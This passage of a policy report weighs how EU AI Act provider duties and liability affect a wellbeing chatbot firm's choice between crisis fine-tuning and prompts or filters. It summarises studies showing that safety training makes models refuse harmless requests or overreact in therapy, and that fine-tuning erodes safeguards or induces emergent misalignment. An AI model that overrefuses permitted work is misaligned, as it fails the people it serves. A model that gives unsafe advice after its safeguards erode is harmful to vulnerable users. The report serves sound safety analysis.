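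The reasons were mostly practical. Two teams said existing models already met their needs. Of the five that fine-tuned, two did so consistently, to handle knowledge specific to a business. The other three did so only for large clients, when training data were available and the benefit justified the cost. Four of the five kept using unmodified models alongside their fine-tuned ones. Training was more common among agents with strict limits on response time. Three of those four agents used it, presumably because a small trained model can replace a larger, slower one.

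With only twenty cases, the true share of teams that do no training could be anywhere from about half to 85%, even if the sample were random. The teams had also all succeeded in putting an agent into use, and they were mostly trying to make it work well rather than to teach it to handle a suicidal user. A team might not mention legal worries unless an interviewer asked. Still, the study suggests that a firm that chooses prompts over training is usually doing what it would have done without the AI Act.

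Data is one obstacle. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) says that methods which change a model's weights need thousands of examples or compute-heavy sampling, although the paper is arguing for an alternative and may therefore emphasize these requirements. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), training one small open model and two closed ones to answer in a natural, conversational tone beat a system prompt even with 100 examples. But learning a tone of voice is probably easier for a model than learning to recognize when a calm message is a sign of danger.

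For crisis training, the examples cost far more than the computing. Suppose a clinician costs €60 an hour and needs ten minutes to write and check each conversation. The 50,000 conversations would then cost €500,000, compared with less than €100 for computing. The firm's €50,000 from the earlier calculation would buy only 5,000 conversations. The firm could have a model draft the rest, but a clinician would still have to check many of them.

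Running the trained model is harder than training it. The tone-of-voice paper calls deployment the major challenge with fine-tuned open models, because the firm has to run the model itself or pay someone to host it. The paper also promotes deployment software from a company called Restack, so its claims that fine-tuning is worthwhile and deployment is difficult may be biased. Deployment is still difficult for a firm without engineers who have done it before. A firm can avoid it by fine-tuning through a closed developer's service, but then has to accept that developer's limits on what it can train.

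Models also go out of date quickly. Cursor's technical report compared Composer 2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while its page for Composer 2.5 compares that model with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A firm can move its system prompt and filter to a new model with fairly small changes, but an adapter works only with the weights it was trained on, so the firm has to train and test a new one. It can reuse the conversations, which were the expensive part.

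These costs reduce the law's influence on what firms do. A liability threshold can deter crisis training only at firms that would otherwise find it worthwhile after paying clinicians and engineers.

### What the compute figures leave open

The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so a modifier below it has no guarantee of avoiding a provider's obligations. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the guidelines as creating a general presumption of significant change above one-third, with a case-by-case assessment of how much modification is enough.

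A small training run could matter if it removed the safeguards from one of the most capable models. The guidelines justify the heavier duties on modifiers of such models partly on the ground that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk. Safety training is less likely to change risk in an unforeseeable way. A modifier could also argue that safety training does not change systemic risk in the relevant sense, citing the European Commission's view that safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk category. However, this reading fits poorly with the wording of the test.

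Secrecy about base models is a problem for some modifiers but not for the wellbeing firm. Suppose it had fine-tuned a closed model without knowing its parameter count or how much text it was trained on. With 150 million tokens, the firm's crisis training could reach the lower fallback only if the model had 37 trillion parameters, about 36 times as many as Kimi K2.5, so the firm could safely conclude that it was below the threshold without knowing more about the model.

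The heavy reinforcement-learning run, by contrast, exceeds the lower fallback on any model with more than about 33 billion parameters. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the run would be at twice the threshold for a modifier that could not estimate the original compute, but at 1/29 of the threshold for one that could. The first modifier might not know it had crossed the threshold, because it needs the number of parameters to calculate its own compute from the formula. The lower fallback could catch a company that did large-scale safety training on a closed model without systemic risk, although few companies probably do this.

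Counting rules can also raise the total. For base models with systemic risk, the modifier must count the compute used to write private training data, including discarded drafts. If the wellbeing firm had to follow this rule, and used a model of the same size to write ten drafts of each conversation, its total would roughly double but still be less than 1/15,000 of the threshold.

Training after the original pretraining is also growing, as the two Composer models show. Relative to the base model's compute, the wellbeing firm's crisis training would have to double 15 times to reach the threshold, while the heavy run would have to double only five times. If successive modifications count together, which the guidelines leave unclear, a company doing one heavy run a month would cross the threshold in two and a half years. Cursor already updates Composer more often than that, training it on real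 users' interactions and releasing an improved version several times a day. If the one-third test ever affects safety work, it will probably be at companies that use reinforcement learning continuously.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to high-risk systems or product liability, where the tests have no minimum amount of compute. A company such as the chain of clinics could buy a high-risk system and become its provider by adding a single small adapter.

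It is hard to say how many companies could be in that position. When the Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The other 15% included systems with only transparency duties, so the high-risk share would have been smaller. But that estimate predates the wide use of general-purpose chatbots, and Schnurr points out that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to establish. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance would treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. A company selling an all-purpose office assistant could therefore have a high-risk system because it forgot to rule out sorting CVs. A customer that then trained the assistant to treat applicants more fairly would have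 to ask whether it had become the provider.

Hacker and Holweg's proposal would also remove some of the certainty that the one-third test gives firms that make small modifications to models. It combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check for whether a modification introduces or amplifies a risk. Training that clearly made a chatbot safer should pass, but the firm would have to do the check first and could no longer settle the question by counting tokens.

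## The case that responsibility makes modifiers safer

A company that has to pay for the harm its product causes has a financial reason to prevent that harm. Many economists who study law consider creating this incentive the main purpose of civil liability. If they are right, making modifiers responsible should lead to more safety training, as long as a firm cannot avoid responsibility by selling a wrapper instead.

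### Care and activity

Suppose a firm spends x on precautions. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The expected cost to everyone together is

x + p(x)·h

If a firm never pays for accidents, its only cost is x, its spending on precautions, so it spends nothing. If it must pay for the harm, h, after every accident, its total cost is x plus the expected harm, and the precautions that minimize that total are also the best for everyone.

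Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compares the two rules on the assumption that courts can judge care correctly, and finds that both make firms careful. The wellbeing firm's figures show why. Training costs €50,000 and cuts the expected harm from €500,000 to €200,000. If the firm has to pay all the damages itself, and a court would consider the training reasonable, its expected costs are these:

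| Rule | Cost without training | Cost with training | Saving from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | €0 | €50,000 | −€50,000 |
| Strict liability | €500,000 | €250,000 | €250,000 |
| Negligence | €500,000 | €50,000 | €450,000 |

Negligence gives the firm more reason to train, because a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the deaths that still happen.

Negligence and strict liability lead to different amounts of an activity. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers pay nothing under negligence for the pedestrians they still hit, so fares leave out that cost and people take too many taxis. Strict liability makes the drivers pay, so fares rise and people take fewer taxis. Similarly, suppose the chatbot would earn €150,000 before any of these costs. Under negligence, the firm trains it, launches it and keeps €100,000. Under strict liability, the firm would lose €100,000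 by launching, so it does not launch.

The chatbot's users are its customers, which matters in Shavell's analysis. If diners knew how likely each restaurant was to poison them, dirty restaurants would lose business and kitchens would stay clean without liability. But if diners knew only the average risk, a restaurant that spent more on hygiene could not charge more for its meals, so none would spend more. People choosing a wellbeing app are much like diners who know only the average risk, because they cannot easily tell whether its makers trained it to notice warning signs such as a user giving away their dog. Without liability, a firm would therefore gain little in the market from adding that training.

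This argument assumes that the law holds the firm responsible for selling the chatbot, in which case liability encourages safety fine-tuning as a precaution. If the firm instead became responsible only by modifying a model, it could avoid liability by doing less fine-tuning. The dispute over thresholds is largely about which of these describes the law.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Under the least-cost-avoider principle from economics, whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it. Hacker and Holweg use this principle to defend duties on base-model developers, since one developer can fix a problem at the source more cheaply than a thousand integrators can fix it separately.

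That works for failures that matter in every product, such as helping someone make a weapon. It works less well for a crisis in a wellbeing chat, because the firm knows that its users are lonely adults who tend to write late at night, and the base-model developer does not. Williams and colleagues observe that developers are unlikely to know enough about each sector to adapt a model to many different uses, or to be able to predict the risks of every modification. They also warn that modifiers may lack the access or information to find and reduce risks in a model someone else made. Liability cannot make a firm fix a problem it cannot find, so a developer that keeps its model closed may have to share more before the firm becomes the cheapest avoider.

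Hacker and Holweg think a base-model developer should generally not be liable for risks that arise solely from how someone else uses its model, unless, for example, it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. They contrast a model writing a funny birthday poem with one giving mental health advice. The wellbeing firm chose the more dangerous use by selling the model to people under stress, whether or not it did any training.

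### A wrapper does not escape liability

The wellbeing firm sells the finished chatbot, so it is already the chatbot's provider and manufacturer, whether or not it trains the model. Hacker and Holweg count six ways to become a provider under the AI Act, and four require no training. A company can build a model into a system, put its name on a high-risk system, put its name on a general-purpose model, or repurpose an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

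The Product Liability Directive also helps claimants by letting courts presume, in some situations, that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Hacker and Holweg expect these presumptions to matter particularly in machine-learning cases. A wrapper runs on a machine-learning model too, so a firm does not avoid the presumptions by leaving the weights alone.

Negligence law can also apply to a company that only builds a wrapper around a model. In one of Hacker and Holweg's scenarios, a factory maintenance assistant retrieves instructions from a company's outdated documents, and a worker gets hurt. The company that built the assistant never changed the model's weights, yet Hacker and Holweg think it would "quite clearly be liable" under tort law. In their view, everyone in the supply chain must take the steps that are possible and reasonable given their control over the system.

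A 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice supports this. Google's autocomplete feature had suggested defamatory words to people who typed in someone's name, and the court held that Google had a duty to act once it knew of the problem, even though software had produced the suggestions automatically. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same reasoning to companies that customise generative models or offer them to the public. If a user's sister wrote to the wellbeing firm to say that the chatbot had missed obvious signs of danger, the firm could not defend itself by saying it had only written the prompt.

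Negligence law can also hold a firm liable for precautions it didn't take. A bereaved family's lawyer would point out that crisis training would have cost €50,000, far less than the €300,000 of expected harm. The firm might reply that its prompt and filter were reasonable precautions, and a court could agree. But the firm would still have to defend its decision not to train, just as a firm that had trained would have to defend its choice of examples.

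For a company that sells its own finished product, training therefore adds fairly little to the liability it already faces. This reasoning doesn't apply to the chain of clinics that buys the chatbot from the firm, because the chain starts out as neither provider nor manufacturer and could become both by retraining a high-risk version.

### Suits over missing safeguards

The best-known American case never reached a verdict. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Her suit claimed product liability and negligence (Mealey's, *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies*, 2026). In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI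 agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The federal court in Florida then dismissed Garcia's case, and the parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The settlement shows that a chatbot company can face costs over a death, but the case produced no ruling on which safeguards the company should have had.

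On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Their main charge is that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also accuse the company of testing new models too little and relying on guardrails that are easy to get around. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring stronger protections (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*).

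OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version, but that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found some of its protections did not work as intended. A company that adds safeguards can still face suits over the period before it had them.

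Other states are suing OpenAI too. Florida filed in June, and in September a federal judge sent its case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Texas has made similar claims about harmful advice and addiction (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California followed in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The cases are too new for any to have reached trial.

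Most of the state claims rest on consumer protection law, which penalises misleading statements. A company could reduce the risk of such claims by promising less, without making its chatbot safer. Negligence claims depend more directly on the safeguards, and come mainly from families and injured users. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents them, announced three new negligence suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts have combined many of the group's earlier cases against OpenAI into one proceeding.

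A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts accept such arguments, companies will face less pressure to add safeguards than one might expect from the number of lawsuits.

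OpenAI trains its own models, and so did Character.AI when Setzer used it. These suits therefore cannot show how a court would divide blame between a base-model developer and an integrator. Futurism reports that Character.AI has since moved towards open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, so a court might have to decide that question in a future suit against the company.

Utah has already sued an integrator. Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, introduced a chatbot called My AI in 2023 that relies on OpenAI's technology, but the state sued only Snap. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) accuses Snap of launching the chatbot "without proper testing and safety protocols". In tests on accounts for underage users, it advised a 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. According to News From The States, an unredacted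 version of the complaint describes senior engineering managers at Snap calling the launch "reckless" because of insufficient testing.

The allegations against Snap are unproven, and the chatbot is a small part of a complaint mostly about addictive design and dangers to children on Snapchat. Like the October suits, the case relies on consumer protection law, along with a privacy statute. Still, it is the clearest sign that a firm cannot count on its supplier to take the blame for a product it sells under its own name.

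### The firm's calculation with a liable wrapper

In the earlier decision model, the wellbeing firm bore half the damages if it did not train, and at least half if it did. The argument about wrappers suggests that training could lower its share instead. Suppose the firm bears 90% of the damages without training, because a court finds it neglected a cheap precaution. With training, it bears 50%, because it took more care and can show that many of the remaining failures come from the base model.

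Without training, the firm expects to pay €450,000 (10% × 0.9 × €5 million). With training, it expects to pay €100,000 (4% × 0.5 × €5 million). The firm therefore trains, because the expected saving of €350,000 is more than twice the €170,000 that training costs when there is a 30% chance of €400,000 in provider duties.

| Firm's share of damages without training | Share with training | Gain from training | Does it train at a cost of €170,000? | It trains if the chance of provider duties is below |
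|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | €70,000 | No | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | €150,000 | No | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | €270,000 | Yes | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | €350,000 | Yes | 75% |

The third row matters most for the argument because it shows that the firm still trains even if training does nothing to lower its share of the damages. The firm pays for most of the harm either way, and training makes harm less likely. Its choice depends on how much of the damages the seller of a wrapper has to pay. If the firm would pay a 0.5 share for a trained product, it trains as long as its share for a wrapper would be above 0.54.

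The last row slightly overstates the benefit to society. Training prevents €300,000 of expected harm, and the other €50,000 of the firm's gain is a cost the firm passes to others, such as the base-model developer. No court seems to have set these shares for a wrapper and a fine-tuned model, so either pair of figures could be closer to the truth.

### Hacker and Holweg's test

Whether responsibility makes modifiers safer also depends on which changes trigger provider duties. Hacker and Holweg propose a test meant to concentrate those duties on dangerous changes. They reject two simpler rules. One would treat all fine-tuning as potentially substantial until thorough testing showed that the risks had not materially changed, which could overwhelm small firms. The other would depend only on the amount of compute used, which would miss a small training run that made a model much more dangerous.

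Their own test keeps the one-third compute threshold and adds a check below it. A modifier above the threshold becomes a provider unless it has extensive evidence that the change was insubstantial. A modifier below the threshold carries out a "consequence scan", which considers how the change could affect everyone with a stake in the product. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product could fail and ranking them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. If the scan finds major risks from the modification, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used.

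For example, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the test, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The test also covers wrappers. Someone who writes a system prompt telling a model to produce hate speech could become a provider, as could someone who builds a search tool that draws on sensitive documents from a nuclear agency. This gives a firm less reason to choose a wrapper just to avoid provider duties, though Hacker and Holweg expect most prompts and retrieval systems to pass.

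The test is less clear about safety training. Hacker and Holweg would count a modifier that uses reinforcement learning as a new provider unless testing shows that the risks have stayed stable. But they also call a modification insubstantial if it reduces several risks and worsens only one, as long as the reduced risks are those most relevant to the product's purpose. Crisis training fits both descriptions. It might use reinforcement learning based on clinicians' rankings of replies, and make the chatbot much better at recognising danger but a little too quick to offer a helpline number.

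Testing can reconcile the two statements. The firm would be presumed a provider unless it showed that its training improved what mattered most. On that reading, a careful modifier can shed the provider's duties, while one that doesn't test its change keeps them all. The presumption still seems too broad for a small firm. Hacker and Holweg justify it partly by how much compute reinforcement learning can use, citing an estimate that further training took 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. The wellbeing firm's training would fall far short of that. And if the firm trained on the clinicians' best replies without rankings, teaching the model the same behavior might count as a minor adjustment, which Hacker and Holweg generally treat as insubstantial.

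A firm may be able to prove an improvement with a fairly small test when the failure is common. Suppose the base model misses 10% of the crises in test conversations and the fine-tuned model misses 4%. By the standard sample-size formula, the firm would need about 280 conversations per model for an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Rare side effects are harder to detect. If fine-tuning raised the rate of some kind of harmful reply from one in 1,000 conversations to two in 1,000, the firm would need about 23,500 conversations per model for the same chance of detecting the increase.

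The firm could also use the results in court. Hacker and Holweg advise modifiers to keep thorough records, partly because of the directive's presumptions about defects, and they think following recognised good practice can help show reasonable care. Some of the money a firm spends on provider duties therefore also strengthens its defence against civil claims. The decision model omits this benefit, so it overstates how much those duties discourage training.

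The test is only a proposal, and the Commission's guidelines don't include a consequence scan. Hacker and Holweg also want lawmakers to create lighter duties for modifiers. A firm making a substantial modification would have to evaluate its risks in proportion to the change, and a firm making a minor one would need only an internal analysis and documentation.

### Where the incentive weakens

Liability gives a firm little incentive to add safety training if it cannot pay the damages. If the wellbeing firm owns only €300,000 and has no insurance, it loses at most €300,000 after a death, however large the award. Cutting the chance of a death from 10% to 4% saves it €18,000, so it would not spend €50,000 on training. The training would be worthwhile only if the firm had more than about €830,000 in assets, or about €2.7 million if it also faced €120,000 in expected provider costs. Hacker and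 Holweg approve of small firms getting no general discount on liability, but that does not help a family suing a bankrupt firm.

Insurance would ensure that more families got paid, but it would encourage safety training only if insurers could tell which chatbots had been trained and charged less for them. Provider duties have an advantage because a regulator can demand testing before anyone is hurt, even from a firm that couldn't afford €5 million.

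Many victims never recover anything, even from firms that can pay. Under national negligence law in the EU, the claimant usually has to prove fault, which Hacker and Holweg think will be hard and sometimes impossible when several companies contributed to a model. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made this easier, but withdrew it. If only one family in five succeeded, the firm's gain from training in the most favourable case would fall from €350,000 to €70,000. That would still cover the training, but not the expected cost of the provider duties as well.

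A firm that expects to pay damages, and has the money to do so, may decide to leave the market. In Shavell's analysis, this is a good result when a product does more harm than it is worth to its buyers. But a cheap wellbeing app may be worth far more than its price to someone who has nobody else to talk to. If the app closes, some users will move to a large developer's chatbot, which may have had better crisis training, and others will talk to no one. A firm could also withdraw partly, by programming its chatbot to end any conversation that mentions suicide. That might reduce its legal risk, but it would leave the users who most need a good reply without one.

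Liability also does not favour training over other precautions. Suppose a €10,000 filter could cut the chance of a death from 10% to 5%, and courts regarded it as reasonable care, so that the firm's share fell to one half. The firm would gain €325,000 from the filter. Training that lowered the chance further, to 4%, would save it only another €25,000, half the training's cost. Responsibility would therefore make the firm safer by leading it to buy the filter, but would not lead it to do the training.

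## Whether prompts and filters can replace safety training

In the last example, a €10,000 filter did almost as much good as crisis training, but that result came only from the invented figures. If real filters work that well, a law that steers firms away from training does their users little harm. But if filters miss people whom training would have caught, such as the user who is giving away the dog, the law leaves those people in danger.

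### How each safeguard would work on the chatbot

A language model rereads the conversation, including the system prompt, each time it writes a reply. The firm can therefore write a prompt that tells it to watch for goodbyes, gifts of prized possessions and sudden calm after a long low period, as well as the word "suicide". Such a prompt takes an afternoon to write and is easy to change. But the model still has to recognise these signs when they appear. If it doesn't connect the user's calm mood with their having given their dog to a neighbour, the instruction has no effect. The firm can include a few worked examples in the prompt, but not thousands.

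A filter that checked one message at a time would pass both the messages of a user who feels calm and the breathing exercise, which is a harmless reply to most people. The filter has to check the whole conversation to flag this user. After an alarm, the software could show a banner, replace the reply, alert a person, or give the chatbot new instructions.

Training changes how the model itself responds, so a model trained on the clinicians' conversations might ask about the dog even when no filter flags the message. It can also ask a gentle question when it is unsure. But training can affect every reply, including those about sleep or work, and the firm cannot read the weights to see what the model has learned.

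*Lattice* (2026), a paper on filters that update their own rules, describes a similar trade-off. Safety training can work very well on cases like those in its data, while fixed-rule filters struggle with new kinds of problems and with problems that develop over several messages.

### What a system prompt can change

Prompts strongly affect wellbeing advice, sometimes for the worse. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) gave six models 80 invented messages in which users described an unhealthy habit and wanted approval or help with it. Each model answered every message three times, once with no system prompt, once with a prompt to be supportive, and once with a prompt to strongly validate the user's feelings. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the 1,440 replies from 0 to 2 on several measures, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand.

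The supportive prompt made replies warmer with no significant loss of safety. The strongly validating prompt cut the average score for recognising risk from 1.60 to 1.26, and the score for suggesting human or professional help from 1.26 to 0.75. When one user asked for encouragement to continue a streak of days without speaking to anyone, several replies praised the isolation as a strength. Claude and MiniMax stayed safe under all three prompts, while Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen became much less safe.

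A wellbeing firm might easily write the validating prompt, since lonely customers want warmth. The prompt would make its chatbot more dangerous without changing the model's weights, and how much more dangerous would depend largely on how the base-model developer had trained the model.

Lalwani and Salam did not test a prompt written to prevent suicide. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used prompts to encourage appropriate replies once a chatbot had detected suicide risk. More than a third of the replies were still inappropriate, mainly because the model took too little account of the earlier conversation and underestimated the danger. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. A firm that relies on a prompt alone inherits this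 weakness, the most important one for the user with the dog.

### Filters that read the whole conversation

Ready-made filters often flag sensitive topics rather than danger. According to *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), these filters may treat a user who recalls self-harm from years ago like one who is planning it now, and may miss early or indirect signs of danger. This is a serious fault in therapy, because people who get a crisis message whenever they mention a painful memory may stop talking.

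MindGuard is a family of small filters built to make this distinction. Psychologists helped define three categories: safe, risk of self-harm and risk of harm to others. The filters were trained on conversations from about 300 scenarios, in which one AI model played the patient, a second played the therapist and a third labelled each of the patient's messages. For the test, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages.

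The best filter had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen dangerous message as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one about 98% of the time. But this score depends on few cases, because only about 42 messages (3.7%) were dangerous, and only half of those concerned self-harm.

Areias and colleagues built a similar filter into a complete wrapper. The filter reads each new message together with everything before it. If it detects possible danger, a larger model checks whether the danger is current and rules out figures of speech and past events. If that model confirms the danger, the software gives the chatbot instructions based on clinical guidelines. The chatbot still writes the reply, so the user gets an answer that fits the conversation instead of a stock message.

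To test the wrapper, the team had an AI model play 200 patients based on real accounts of mental health problems. The patients talked to GPT-5-chat, a closed model, or Qwen3.5-27B, an open one, with and without the wrapper. Five psychologists judged the 662 conversations without knowing which ones had used the wrapper. The table gives the estimated chance that a chatbot responded to danger without underreacting or overreacting.

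| Chatbot | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% |

These estimates are rough. The plausible range for GPT-5-chat with the wrapper is about 69% to 97%. Even so, the open model improved a great deal and ended up about level with the closed one, without any change to its weights. The wellbeing firm also uses an open model, so it might gain a lot from a wrapper like this.

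The wrapper detected 92% of the conversations that at least one psychologist considered dangerous, and it did no worse in long conversations than in short ones. It usually flagged the same message as the psychologists, but its average delay was almost two turns, and a late alarm doesn't help if the user has already closed the app.

Crises are rare, so a filter also has to avoid false alarms. In a separate test on single messages written by people, Areias and colleagues found that the filter alone caught 88.8% of dangerous messages and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. With the larger model checking its alarms, it caught 87.7% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. If 100 out of every 10,000 messages were dangerous, the filter alone would catch 89 of them and raise 990 false alarms, while the filter with the check would catch 88 and raise 158.

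Nearly all the researchers behind both projects work for Sword Health, which has an interest in the results. The wrapper's main test also used simulated patients, who may be easier to read than real ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested two widely available filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and both were almost perfect on artificial conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard still scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Although that test covered harmful conversations in general rather than suicide, it shows that a firm relying on artificial conversations could choose the weaker filter.

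A firm can build a filter without training a model. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes how to turn a general-purpose model into a filter by searching for a system prompt that lets through as many harmless messages as possible, with a statistical guarantee that the share of missed attacks stays below a chosen limit. Such guarantees normally hold only if future messages resemble those used to establish them, and people in crisis may express themselves in ways no test set includes.

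Prompts and filters also work better together. In small experiments reported in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), a safety prompt combined with a filter handled harmless requests better than a filter alone.

### What a few hundred safety examples can do

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) provides the classic evidence that a small amount of safety training can make a model much safer. The researchers trained early open models, using adapters, on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe replies to harmful requests. Without these examples, the main model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made its answers much less harmful and hardly affected its scores on general tests.

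With 2,000 examples, the model overreacted to more than half of 50 harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few such questions. The wellbeing firm would face the same problem if it left out conversations like the one with the nursing student who asks about suicide prevention.

The form of the training examples mattered too. When harmful requests were phrased as instructions, models that had learned to refuse them as questions were more likely to obey than models trained on instructions. Similarly, a chatbot trained on users who describe their despair in long paragraphs might not recognise it in someone who types three words at a time.

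The wellbeing firm should expect a smaller gain than Bianchi and colleagues found, because today's base models already have a great deal of safety training, while the models in that study started with almost none. Refusing a harmful request is also easier than noticing that a calm person is in danger.

More recent medical work found a similar drawback. In *When helpfulness backfires*, researchers trained two models to reject illogical medical requests. On 20 reasonable requests, the trained version of GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and the trained Llama 3 8B with 12. Both did about as well as before on general knowledge tests, so a firm that looked only at those tests would not have noticed the change.

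Too much caution in a model can harm patients. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on two kinds of therapy. One was prolonged exposure, in which a patient deliberately relives a traumatic memory with a therapist's help. The models were almost perfect at acknowledging patients' feelings. But in the most severe cases, a panel of three AI judges gave three of the four models only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. The models calmed patients who needed to stay with the memory, offered false reassurance and referred patients to crisis lines during controlled exercises.

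Suhas and colleagues blame the developers' general safety training, which rewards models for being agreeable and cautious. A little excess caution does less damage in an ordinary wellbeing chatbot than in trauma therapy. But the firm might need to further train the version sold as a treatment for depression just to make it less quick to offer a helpline.

### Training that leaves a model less safe

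A firm that trains its chatbot for an ordinary purpose can weaken its safeguards by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of harmless instructions, then gave them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and by this measure both models had become noticeably less safe. The new training may have overwritten some of the earlier training, or shifted the models so far toward helpfulness that they refused less often.

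Qi and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model as a study aid for teenagers, trusts its original safeguards and does not check whether they survived. The wellbeing firm could make the same mistake when training its chatbot on relaxation exercises. A wrapper is safer than training in this respect because it leaves the developer's safeguards unchanged, although a bad prompt can still undermine them.

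The risk seems to extend to training in specialist fields. Suhas and colleagues cite a test of 27 models in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 during hostile medical conversations. In the same test, training for medicine made models more vulnerable.

Some small training projects look much like the one the wellbeing firm is considering. *Fine tuning SLM/LLMs using MLX*, by engineers at the wellbeing company Calm, describes training small models for mental health support on about 1,750 examples. Calm calls this a proof of concept, says that clinical experts did not review it for medical accuracy, and had no clinical product based on it in use as of January 2026. It considers that amount of data suitable for teaching tone and style, which do not by themselves make a model safe.

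Even training on safety examples can make a model less safe. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,920 examples from a clinical safety dataset. The share of answers that broke the researchers' safety rules rose by 13 to 38 percentage points across three tests.

The model had stopped reliably producing answers in the format that the safety rules required, though its medical reasoning had not got worse. The team added 400 examples of the correct format, and the share of violations fell below its original level. The researchers could fix the fault because they had measured the model before and after training. A firm that released the first version because its training data were about safety would have made its product worse by this measure.

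Training a model on a narrow subject can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to open-ended questions about power and society. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports had a similar effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

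*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran reduced that share to about 21% at best.

One experiment caused the effect with a single adapter of the smallest possible kind, which has one column in B and one row in A. For an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, that means training about 16,000 numbers instead of 67 million. The result supports Hacker and Holweg's objection to a threshold based on compute alone.

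The damage is also uneven, which makes it easy to miss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that after narrow training, a model may answer some kinds of question badly and others well. The model's internal activity before training partly predicted which questions would go wrong. None of the alternative training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well and left the model clearly better behaved.

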